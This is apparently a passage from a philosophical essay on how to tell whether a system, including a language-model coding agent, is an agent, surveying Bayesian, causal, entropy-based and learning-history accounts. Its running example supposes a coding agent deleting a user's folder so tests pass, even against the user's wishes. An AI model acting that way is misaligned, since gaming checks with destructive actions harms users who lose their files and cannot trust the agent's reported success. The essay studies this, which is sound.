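The observer doesn't know which rule or which goal is right, so each family's prediction is a weighted average over its members. Let M_d be the probability that the device family gives to the observed outputs, and M_g the probability that the agent family gives to them. If the observer starts out thinking the two families equally likely, Bayes' rule says that

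P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Any behaviour will fit some rule, but a family that contains every rule has to divide its probability among so many that each gets very little. A goal that predicts nearly as well as the best rule can still score higher overall, because it shares its family's probability with far fewer alternatives.

Orseau and colleagues illustrated this with AlphaGo, a program that plays Go. One part of it reacts to the position on the board without searching ahead. Describing that part as a device would require listing an enormous number of weights, whereas the goal of winning at Go can be stated briefly. A purely reactive system can therefore be classified as an agent. A thermostat is borderline because its rule and its goal are about equally simple.

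They then tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, the triangle's next move depended on its last move and on what was in front of it. Under the agent hypotheses, its goal was to reach one of the balloons. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the probability each family of hypotheses assigned to the triangle's path. A lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of 1 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

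| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then towards another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (probability 0.92) |

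The path that changes direction counts as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals partway through. Without that allowance, the agent family scored 92.1 and the device family did better. Similarly, a goal of avoiding walls might have explained the fourth path, but it was not among the four goals. For the random moves, guessing that all four directions were equally likely would have scored 138.6, better than either family.

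The two families are also hard to separate. A program that calculates the best action for a goal and then performs it is itself a rule from inputs to outputs. If the device family contains every possible program, it therefore contains all the agents too. Describing an agent as a device adds only a fixed length to the description, to specify how to plan. Orseau and colleagues noticed this and suggested that the observer should also penalise programs that take a long time to run.

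### An object, a marker and a magnet

Suppose an object on a line makes ten moves, nine of them towards a marker. One hypothesis is that it moves at random, with each direction equally likely. This gives the exact sequence a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098. Another is that it is an agent that wants to reach the marker and moves towards it with probability 0.9. This gives the sequence a probability of 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 0.0387, which is about 40 times as high. An observer who initially gave the agent hypothesis a probability of 0.1 should raise it to about 0.82.

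Setting the agent's reliability at 0.9 favors the agent hypothesis, because that value fits the moves best. An observer who doesn't know how reliable the agent would be should average over every value from 0 to 1, as Orseau and colleagues do. The probability of the sequence is then 1/110, only about 9 times its probability under the coin hypothesis, and the observer's probability for the agent hypothesis becomes about 0.51.

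Now suppose the object is made of iron and there may be a magnet under the marker. Under this hypothesis, the object also moves towards the marker with probability 0.9, because friction and vibration sometimes push it the wrong way. If the observer starts with probabilities of 0.1 for the agent, 0.1 for the magnet and 0.8 for the coin, the ten moves raise the agent and the magnet to about 0.45 each. A thousand more moves of the same kind would reduce the coin's probability almost to zero and leave the other two equal.

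The observer has to interfere to separate the agent hypothesis from the magnet hypothesis, for example by putting a wall between the object and the marker, with a way around it. A magnet would hold the object against the wall, whereas an agent might go around. If the agent hypothesis gives the detour a probability of 0.9 and the magnet hypothesis gives it 0.01, a single detour favours the agent hypothesis by 90 to 1. But somebody could then propose a device that turns right whenever something blocks it, and the observer would need another experiment.

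The same goes for the coding agent. The hypothesis that it wants the tests to pass predicts its commands much better than the hypothesis that it types at random, but so would almost any other hypothesis. A more serious alternative is that the model continues the text as programmers usually do after such an error message. To distinguish these two explanations, researchers would need to test the agent on projects where the usual response doesn't help.

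### One system, many agents

Other researchers study when a system can be described as if it were an agent, and leave open whether it really is one. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) assumes an observer who knows how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer looks for an imaginary environment, containing an event that counts as success, in which no other behaviour would have a better chance than the system's of succeeding at least once. The imaginary environment represents both what the system believes and what it wants.

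For any system, there is an environment in which its behaviour is the best possible. If the system is deterministic, there is even one in which no other behaviour is as good, because any departure from what the system actually does would make success impossible. By this standard, a stopped clock would count as a perfectly rational agent that believes it will fail if its hands move.

McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to detect agents by their behaviour, and they name Orseau and colleagues' method as one that has to overcome it. The companion paper with the proofs, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), questions whether such methods can distinguish agents from other systems even in principle. However, the theorem applies to a test that accepts any goal. If an observer gives less weight to goals that take longer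 to describe, a goal that spells out every move has no advantage over a list of the moves. McGregor and colleagues concede that their framework can't yet rank one attribution above another, which Dennett's idea requires.

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, also consider the system's internal states. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which a decision-maker earns rewards in a world whose state it can't fully see. Biehl and Virgo ask whether each internal state can be read as a belief about some such world. For the reading to be consistent, the new internal state after every input must stand for the belief that Bayes' rule gives. The outputs must also be the best ones, given those beliefs and some goal. They define an agent as a system together with such an interpretation.

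A simple machine can have many such interpretations. For example, a counter might go up by one when a coin lands heads and down by one when it lands tails, and light a lamp whenever the count is above zero. We can read the count as a belief about which of two coins somebody is tossing, and the lit lamp as a bet on the coin more likely to land heads. If one coin lands heads 60% of the time and the other 40%, each head multiplies the odds by 1.5, so a count of 2 stands for odds of 2.25 to 1. If the figures are 70% and 30%, the same count stands for odds of about 5.4 to 1. Both readings are consistent, and nothing in the machine favours either.

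Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to be consistent, but not to be true of the machine's real surroundings. Their definition is still very strict, because it demands exact Bayesian updating, which presumably no language model achieves.

### Changing what an output does

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that the method of Orseau and colleagues might classify a stone as an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. A stone that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as any agent could. They add that the method can't work when a system makes a single choice between two options, because no goal is shorter to describe than the choice itself.

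"Discovering Agents" proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The stone wouldn't adapt if somebody widened the pipe, but a mouse might adapt to a change in its surroundings. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and can go left or right, but the ice makes it slip the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with probability 0.3. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three-quarters of the time, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows about the ice should start heading left.

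Experimenters can also find out what the mouse wants. They make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up and then change the ice again. If the mouse no longer responds to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese. One could test the coding agent's plan in the same way, by making the tests read a copy of the folder stored elsewhere and leaving a note in the project saying so. If the agent wanted the folder gone only so that the tests would pass, it should now leave the folder alone.

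Kenton and colleagues accept that many familiar machines are not agents by their definition. A thermostat would carry on as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, as an agent, but generally not the trained policy, because it no longer changes.

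A language model with fixed weights may still adapt as the definition requires. Suppose an engineer swaps two commands, so that the one for deleting a folder now archives it and the one for archiving deletes it. If nobody mentions the swap, a coding agent's first command will have the wrong effect, but so would a person's, and the definition requires adaptation only to changes that the system is aware of. If the agent reads about the swap, or sees the result of its first command, it may well use the other command next time, because the new information changes its activations even though its weights stay the same.

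The policy is still frozen in the sense that its function from complete histories to outputs has not changed, but the same may be true of a person over a few minutes, who was already disposed to switch commands on hearing such news. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people usually adapt when suitably informed, and they mention natural language as an easy way to inform them. A model meets that standard for any change that it can learn about from its input and respond to properly. Similarly, *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) requires a system to adapt its behaviour when the expected outcomes of its actions change, which it could do without changing its weights.

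An engineer could fit a thermostat with a sensor that detects reversed heaters. The thermostat would then adapt to that one change, but hardly anyone would call it an agent for that reason. The test is more convincing if it covers many kinds of change, including some that nobody prepared the system for. Systems would then pass it to varying degrees.

### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, wanted a measure that came in degrees. They also objected that the verdict of *Discovering Agents* can change when a modeller describes the same mouse without separate variables for how the ice and the cheese behave. Their alternative, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better a proposed goal predicts a system's decisions than guessing does. For a single decision, the formula is:

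MEG = max_β E[log p_β(d | s) − log(1/n)], where p_β(d | s) = exp(β u(d, s)) / Σ_d′ exp(β u(d′, s))

Here *s* is the situation, *d* is the decision, *n* is the number of options, and *u* is how well an option serves the goal on average. The probabilities p_β have the same form as those a language model computes from its scores. Every option is equally likely when β is 0, and better options become more likely as β grows. These probabilities describe the most random choices compatible with a given level of success, so using them requires no other assumptions about the system. One takes the β that predicts best, averages the prediction score over what the system actually does (the E in the formula), and subtracts the score for blind guessing.

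A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for two options. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. The object on the line scores about 3.68 in total if we treat its moves as ten separate decisions. This is the natural logarithm of the 40-to-1 ratio between the agent and the coin. An iron object pulled by a magnet would score the same.

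MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a simulated world where an agent must reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff by the wind. As they raised the share of random moves from 10% to 90%, the score fell from 2.4 to less than 0.01. In a second experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four, and the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9. When many policies succeed, success is weaker evidence that a system was aiming at the goal. But when they searched for the goal that fitted best, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal explained that behavior better.

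The score depends heavily on what one measures. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score if its goal can be to produce exactly the outputs it produces, as with the stopped clock. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model against the text it writes would not be very informative. For a coding agent, the test results or the state of the folder would be better measures. A high score also may not carry over to new circumstances, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might help separate real goals from ones that happened to fit.

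### The observer's frame

Each of these methods requires someone to choose the rivals, the variables or the possible goals before calculating anything. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, call such choices a reference frame and argue that a system is an agent only relative to one. On their account, adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it.

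They argue that each part depends on a choice. We could draw a learning system's boundary around its whole neural network and its random number generator, or only around the last few layers. Whether the system is the source of an action depends on which variables we put in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has that as its goal, unless we adopt a principle that excludes such goals. A fixed rule is adaptive if any change in its outputs counts as adapting, but not if the rule itself has to change, which is the disagreement about fixed weights. The choice of boundary also matters for the unlikely draw, because the code that draws the token may be part of the agent or part of its surroundings.

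Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their examples is a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every path is equally good, so searching for cheese looks the same as wandering, and MEG gives the mouse a score of zero. They object that MEG confuses having a goal with being able to reach it. But MacDermott and colleagues present MEG as a measure of evidence for a goal, and warn that a lack of evidence does not mean there is no goal. Zero seems the right score for a mouse whose behaviour couldn't show whether it wants cheese.

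Ability can still distort the results in other cases. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that an agent pursuing a goal may fail consistently because it lacks the skill to reach it. The paper therefore tests the agent's capabilities first, then changes the environment and adds tasks with several goals. It also examines the agent's internal representations.

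Rajcic and Søgaard's point about detail is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and there is always a more specific goal that fits everything it has done so far. Experimenters can offer it other food, but they can't rule out every alternative. Still, the mouse has a goal under all of these hypotheses. We often don't know exactly what a person wants either, and that seldom makes us doubt that they want something.

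They also consider two mice that can smell the cheese and watch each other. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to think. The calculations soon become unmanageable. That limits what researchers can measure in practice, but an answer that is too hard to compute may still be objective.

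*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that if agency depended on a frame, it would be a property of a perspective and not of the system. The paper proposes sorting systems into three classes by how they process information and reserving agency for the highest. But the argument about perspective restates Abel and colleagues' view without refuting it, and they could answer the proposal by saying that choosing where the highest class begins is itself a choice of frame.

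A better reply is that something can be relative and still objective. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 200 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and everyone who specifies the same frame gets the same answer. Likewise, two observers who compare the same agent with the same coin will both get a ratio of about 40. The analogy is incomplete, because physicists have exact rules for converting speeds from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues have not yet defined their frames mathematically. They suggest that one might choose the frame that predicts or explains best, which would be a return to Dennett's view.

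### Functional intentionality

In *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, Chiappetta and Mahari (2026) address a more practical question, how closely people should supervise an AI system. Their Functional Intentionality Test rates a system from 0 to 4 on each of five qualities: purpose, foresight, volition (starting things without a prompt), temporal commitment (keeping to a plan despite interruptions) and coherence. The average rating places the system at one of five levels, with level 3 starting at 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. For example, they estimate that an imaginary assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little oversight would score about 3.0, and they suggest that a lawyer should have to approve its key clauses.

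Chiappetta and Mahari call the test a proposal, not a validated benchmark, and say that it does not attribute consciousness or moral agency to any system. Unlike the methods above, the test does not compare a goal with a rival explanation, so a high score would not show that a system has goals. Averaging can also hide a low score, since a system with 0 for purpose and 4 for everything else would still score 3.2 and reach level 3. Measuring volition makes sense if the worry is a lack of supervision, but an agent that only follows instructions can still act intentionally. Because the test rates whole systems, the coding agent would get the same score in all four deletion cases, including the one in which an intruder wrote the command.

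## Learning as the source of a system's own reasons

Two systems can behave identically in every situation even though an engineer wired one to respond as it does and the other learned what to do from the results of its own attempts. The American philosopher Fred Dretske thought that only the one that learned performs actions, because only it has its own reasons for what it does.

### Triggering and structuring causes

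Dretske's book *Explaining Behavior* (1988) begins with the worry that biological explanations of behavior may leave no role for reasons. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates this with a man called Fred, who walks into the kitchen because he wants a drink and believes he can get one there. But nerve impulses make his muscles contract, and a finished biology would explain every contraction, so it is unclear what his desire and belief have left to explain.

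Dretske replied that biology and reasons explain different things. He took behaviour to be the whole process of an internal state causing a movement. If an experimenter lifts a rat's paw, the rat has not behaved, because the main cause of the movement is outside it. When the rat does behave, the triggering cause is what set the process off. The structuring cause is what made that internal state produce that movement rather than another.

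Lockery and Stich illustrate this with a friend's garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The rising temperature bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the motor. That triggering cause doesn't explain the most puzzling part, which is why anyone would connect a thermostat to a garage door. Perhaps somebody did it to cool the house, or as a joke. For a language model, the triggering cause of an output is the text in its input, and the structuring cause is mostly the training that set its weights.

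According to Dretske, reasons are structuring causes. In his account, one thing indicates another if the two reliably go together. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew well in its fifth year, and in a dry region it may also indicate heavy rain. But the ring doesn't represent the rain, because nothing in the tree uses it as a sign of rain. An internal state represents something only when it has come to control behaviour because of what it indicates.

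Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, condenses the theory into three conditions. For an output of some kind to be an action:

1. internal states of a certain type must be correlated with some feature of the environment;
2. the system must have learned to produce that kind of output when it is in such a state;
3. it must have learned this partly because of the correlation.

An individual output is then an action if such a state causes it by the route that learning established.

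Suppose a bird's visual system enters a particular state whenever red pellets are in view. While exploring, the bird pecks at a few and finds them good to eat, and its brain gradually links that state to pecking. If the state had occurred at random, pecking in response to it would have brought no more food than pecking at other times, and the link would not have formed. So the state now makes the bird peck partly because it indicates red pellets. Dretske concluded that the state amounts to a belief that there are red pellets in front of the bird. He identified the desire with the bird's tendency to form such links when they lead to a certain result, as Ludwig (1993) explains in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*. The bird therefore has simple counterparts of the belief and pro attitude that Davidson required.

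The bend in a thermostat's metal strip also indicates the temperature, and it controls the heater because of what it indicates. But an engineer who knew about the correlation wired it that way, so the reason for the wiring is the engineer's. Dretske's paper *Machines, Plants and Animals* (1999) adds the example of the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Something inside the plant must correlate with the season and cause the change, but no plant learned to do this. Natural selection favoured ancestors that happened to have the arrangement, and each plant inherits it.

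### Whether learning is necessary

Dennett objected in *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991) that Dretske gave no clear reason why the link has to come from learning, when evolution or design could set up the same one. A newly hatched gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill without having learned to, and its pecking looks as much like an action as the pecking of the bird with the pellets. Frankfurt's spider is a similar case, since it inherits most of its way of walking.

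The obvious reply is that thermostats and plants would count as agents without the learning requirement. Butlin calls this simple but unsatisfying. He suggests adding that an agent must be autonomous in the sense of a standard AI textbook, so its behaviour must depend partly on more than what its designers knew. He then grants the requirement for the sake of argument. Some condition does have to exclude the thermostat, but it might not be learning. Bennett's unity condition also excludes the thermostat, and it might admit the gull.

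Ludwig raised a different problem for Dretske's view. If you became convinced that somebody had existed for only five minutes, you would still explain what he did by citing his reasons, but on Dretske's view he has had almost no time to acquire any. Butlin accepts this consequence, and thinks that a perfect replica of an adult, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. Many people will find that hard to believe, since the replica would behave just as the original would.

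Ludwig also pointed out that beliefs produce behaviour only in combination with other beliefs and desires. If I believe that you have insulted me, I may return the insult, hit you, plot against you or do nothing, depending on what else I believe and want. The belief therefore wasn't selected to produce any single movement. Likewise, a model that represents a folder as an obstacle might delete it, rename it or ask the user about it. Dretske could reply that learning gives a state a role in combination with other states, but Ludwig doubted that anything like simple reinforcement could do that. It is easier to imagine now than in 1993, because training a neural network adjusts many weights together and so shapes how states combine.

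His most technical objection is about timing. On Dretske's account, a state acquires its meaning only when it comes to control behaviour, so its earlier correlation with red pellets, not its meaning, must explain how it came to do so. This seems right, and it weakens Dretske's claim to have shown how meanings cause things. It is less of a problem for using learning to tell actions from mere happenings, because the correlation and the learning still explain the bird's pecking, and the thermostat has no parallel to this.

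Dretske did not think his theory allowed for machine agents. Butlin notes that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, because he thought intelligence must come from learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Yet *Explaining Behavior* had already discussed learning in artificial neural networks.

### An image classifier and a game player

Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, it receives an image and assigns a probability to each category, and an algorithm compares the result with the correct label and adjusts the weights. After enough images, pictures of pandas produce a characteristic pattern of activations, which produces the answer "panda". The network learned to respond this way because the pattern correlates with pictures of pandas.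 It therefore satisfies all three conditions, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. Like a heart, it has a function without being an agent.

AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the correct answer and the system's output has no effect on what it sees next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a number, called the reward, and each output helps determine the next input. A system called DQN learned this way to play Atari video games at a human level. Its inputs were the pixels on the screen, its outputs were the moves available to a human player, and its reward was the change in the score. A move that earns no points may still be necessary to reach a part of the game with many points to win, so DQN had to learn which moves were worth making for the sake of later ones.

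Butlin calls an output instrumental if a system produces it because it contributes to good results over a whole episode of interaction. On his amended account, an entity is an agent only if it produces some of its outputs through a learning process sensitive to that contribution.

DQN's method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will eventually follow from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, it corrects the estimate:

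Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

*R* is the reward just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the learner's current estimate of the value of the action that looks best in its new state. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α determines how far the estimate moves. The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the old estimate and the value calculated from the latest step.

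Suppose that α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and every estimate starts at zero. In state 1, one choice gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The other gives no reward but leads to state 2, where the next choice gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The estimates along the longer route change as follows.

| Passes completed | First step, taken in state 1 | Second step, taken in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
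| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |

The first pass adds nothing to the value of the first step, because the learner has not yet assigned any value to state 2. On the second pass, the first step's value rises by half of 0.9 × 5, to 2.25. The estimate for the immediate payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and can never exceed 1. After two passes, the first step therefore has the higher estimate, although it brings no reward itself. With further passes, its value approaches 9.

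The learner has to try the longer route. If it always picked the option with the highest estimate and happened to take the immediate payoff once, it would keep taking it forever, so programmers make such systems try other options at random. The result also depends on the discount, γ. If γ were below 0.1, the first step could never be worth more than 1, and the learner would choose the immediate payoff.

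A supervised learner could learn to make the same choices if someone labelled state 1 with the correct answer. But the person who wrote the label would have known about the 10, and the learner would only have copied the answer. Butlin therefore denies that a system trained by supervised learning to mimic a reinforcement learner is an agent, even if it mimics perfectly. The value of later rewards explains the reinforcement learner's behaviour, but it explains the mimic's behaviour only through the training data.

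Other methods of reinforcement learning also meet his condition. One learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to calculate several steps ahead. Another, Monte Carlo control, records how much reward followed each choice and favours the choices with the best averages. A program that plans with a model supplied by its programmer does not qualify, because it has learned nothing. Systems for solving bandit problems, in which the only task is to find out which of several levers gives the most reward and pulling one never changes the situation, generally do not qualify either.

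Excluding bandits probably does not exclude Dretske's bird, even though the bird gets its food as soon as it pecks. The learning process that taught it to peck could also have taught it to turn over a leaf to find the pellets. The process has to be sensitive to later effects, but not every lesson has to make use of that sensitivity.

*Discovering Agents* attributed agency only to the training process, because a trained policy no longer changes. But Butlin thinks a system with frozen weights is still an agent, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. His view also implies that a system becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

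*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) offers a rival definition, on which the essential property of an agent is the ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. A mimic with this ability would be an agent, however it had learned. Butlin objects that accounts based only on what happens at the moment of choice have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from DQN, because neither does much reasoning before it responds. This is a problem only for those who think DQN is an agent, and a defender of the rival definition could deny that.

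### Language models

Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, resembles AlexNet's training more than DQN's. The actual next word serves as the correct answer, and the model's prediction has no effect on what comes next in the training text. Butlin concluded in 2022 that models with only this training are not agents. Their training never rewarded them for choosing words for the sake of later ones, though this would be useful when they write a paragraph, because each word becomes part of the next input. At most, such a model might look ahead at how a sentence could continue in order to predict the next word better, and Butlin doesn't count that as agency either.

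A language model of this kind is in some ways like the mimic. People wrote most of its training text, often to persuade or instruct someone, and the model learned to continue that text without having to persuade or instruct anyone. If it writes a persuasive letter, the purpose that explains the wording belongs to the people whose letters it learned from.

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes reinforcement learning as moving the target of training from predicting the next token to maximising a cumulative value. In one common form, the reward is a score for a whole answer. Each token influences the tokens after it, and the score arrives only at the end, so the model can learn to begin an answer in a way that makes a good ending possible. But if each training episode ends after one scored answer, choosing an answer is like pulling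 a lever in a bandit problem, where each choice is rewarded separately. The model then has no opportunity to learn that asking a question now would lead to a better answer later.

Training on long tasks provides that opportunity. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from fixed objectives in narrow environments towards systems that plan over long periods and change strategy as they go. A coding agent in training might run dozens of commands before an automatic check decides whether it has succeeded. Training can favour reading an error log because it helps the agent choose a better edit, even though reading the log doesn't itself fix anything. The commands correspond to the steps of the longer route in the numerical example.

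The abstract of Butlin's later paper *The agency in language agents* starts from the doubt that language agents are really agents, since they choose what to do by querying a language model. According to the teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, his answer depends on the system. A chatbot with no training beyond prediction is a borderline case, because it may learn something about what works from the conversation. One trained on human feedback is sensitive to instrumental value from token to token, but not from one turn of a conversation to the next. He counts the simulated villagers in a well-known experiment as agents. They store memories, reflect on them and consult a list of goals. His clearest case is Reflexion, a system that evaluates its own attempts and uses the results to improve.

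These verdicts are about systems, but a single system may produce outputs with different histories. A coding agent probably indents its code in the usual way because programmers do, which it learned from prediction. If it runs the tests before changing anything, it may do so because that led to success in training. We can't sort the outputs just by asking which ones training rewarded, because many methods make everything in a successful attempt more likely, including a pointless phrase such as "Let me take a look". Biologists have a similar problem with genes that spread only because they sit next to useful ones. An output has inherited a purpose from reinforcement learning only if its effects helped to bring about the reward and that is why training preserved it.

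By that standard, the same deletion could be an action in one model and not in another. In the unlikely draw, the deletion command had a probability of 0.001. That probability might be left over from a pretraining habit that reinforcement has almost eliminated. The effects of deleting folders would then explain why the command is rare, but not why it occurs at all, and the deletion would serve no purpose of the agent's. Alternatively, the probability might have risen from one in a million because deleting an obstructive folder sometimes earned a reward. The deletion would then be an early instance of a strategy that the agent is learning. Developers who had kept earlier versions of the model could find out which happened by running them all from the same point.

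The plan is an action if reinforcement on earlier tasks shaped the model's response to obstacles. The inserted command isn't an action, because it didn't come from any internal state of the model. With the garbled command, the model's own command could be an action with an unintended result, much as on Davidson's view.

An agent's learning history might also settle what goal it was pursuing, which its behaviour often leaves open. If the reward in training depended on passing tests, then training gave the agent the goal of passing tests, and a deletion that makes the tests pass succeeds by that standard, even if the user objects. But if the tests in every training task passed exactly when the software worked, then passing tests and producing working software earned the same rewards, and the history doesn't show which goal the agent learned.

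A history of reinforcement doesn't guarantee that a model will pursue its goal with all its ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea et al., 2025) measured how far models used their capabilities towards a goal they had been given. Most of the models tested were fairly good at estimating a block's height from noisy measurements when that was the whole task, but much worse when it was one part of a larger task. The paper concluded that most models were not fully goal-directed. It tested models available in early 2025, and coding agents have since become much better at long tasks. Falling short of full ability also doesn't rule out acting, since a tired or distracted person still acts.

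Acting for a reason takes more than minimal agency. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that systems that search ahead using a model of their environment can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. A coding agent that considers what would happen if it deleted the folder, and deletes it as a result, might qualify. He is more cautious about desires. The slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* report that he uses the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man whose internal state makes him turn on every radio he sees, though he sees nothing good about doing so. The man has something like a goal, but it's odd to say that he wants the radios on. Butlin thinks genuine desires must also figure in practical reasoning and arise in a way that tends to make them fit together. The simulated villagers fail the second requirement because their designers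 gave them their goals. A system without desires in Butlin's sense might still meet Davidson's weaker standard, since Davidson's pro attitudes include bare urges.

### Standards that come from staying alive

Others object that neither learning nor reward can give a system standards of its own. A bacterium needs sugar to keep itself going, so swimming towards sugar is good for the bacterium, whatever anyone else thinks. Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde argue that an agent's norms come from this need to keep itself going. A living system must constantly rebuild itself or cease to exist, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard. *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents* (2018) calls such behaviour "intrinsically normative". Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, describe the common idea behind this view, that the way living things are organised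 gives them a special causal power over themselves. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the approach to ChatGPT and conclude that it is not an autonomous agent, partly because it neither produces itself through its own activity nor generates its own norms.

This view and Dretske's have opposite implications for the simplest cases. On this view, a bacterium acts because it maintains itself, but Dretske would deny that it acts if evolution, rather than learning, set its responses. DQN learned to play Atari games, so its moves would count as actions on Dretske's view, but not on this one, because nothing in a game affects DQN's continued existence.

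In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) make the sceptical case in more detail. They distinguish basic agency from the fuller autonomy of a person who can reflect on her own values, and argue that current AI lacks both. Following Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, they hold that a basic agent must interact with its environment, operate without constant outside direction, and change its behaviour through experience. They argue that while a bacterium continuously adjusts to survive, a machine-learning system only optimises an outcome that its designers specified in advance, so its goals are more apparent than real. They also argue that language models respond mechanically to prompts, learn nothing from events as they happen, and cannot go beyond their training.

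The charge that AI systems are static is the weakest part of this case. As the example of the swapped commands showed, a coding agent can adjust to what it reads while its weights stay the same. The bacterium also adjusts constantly, using a procedure that it inherited and never revises. It swims in straight runs, tumbles at random to change direction, and tumbles less often when the food around it is getting denser. If the bacterium can be an agent while following a fixed procedure, fixed weights should not rule out agency in a model.

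The charge about objectives is more serious, because designers do choose the reward. In the numerical example, they also chose the discount that made the longer route worth taking. But they didn't tell the learner to take that route, and engineers who reward a coding agent for passing tests often can't foresee how it will pass them. Formosa and colleagues could reply that only the means are the system's own, and that its end still comes from somebody else. Yet the bacterium did not choose survival as its end either. And, as with the employee who does what her manager asks, an end with an outside origin doesn't seem to rule out minimal agency. (Whether it undermines fuller autonomy, as they suggest when they compare AI systems to people raised under oppression, is a separate matter.)

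The remaining part of the objection is that the bacterium has something at stake. If it swims the wrong way for long enough, it dies, whereas a coding agent that fails every test carries on as before. Training offers a partial parallel, since failure during training changes the weights that produced it. But those changes eliminate tendencies, and it would be a stretch to say that the system itself was in danger.

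This difference may not matter for action. People on hunger strike act deliberately, and against their own survival. Those who think agency requires a living body can reply that human agency grew out of self-maintenance and later acquired other standards, such as loyalty to a cause. But this reply concedes that an action can be subject to a standard other than survival, and they still have to explain why such standards could never arise without starting from a living body.

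To test whether action requires self-maintenance, we can imagine two coding agents with the same training and weights. One pays for its computing time from its earnings and shuts down permanently if the money runs out. The other has a sponsor who covers all its expenses. Each deletes a folder because the folder makes the tests fail. If action required self-maintenance, and paying for computing time counted as self-maintenance, only the first agent would have acted, although the same internal process led to both deletions. A defender of the requirement would probably answer that earning money is nothing like metabolism, because the agent doesn't rebuild the machine it runs on. In that case neither agent has acted, and the defender still has to explain what rebuilding one's own body contributes to deleting a folder for a reason.

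## Moral agency as something that develops

Reward can teach a coding agent which commands lead to passing tests. Children also learn which of their actions other people resent, forgive or feel grateful for. Some philosophers think people become moral agents partly through these reactions, and that adults help by treating children as responsible before they fully are.

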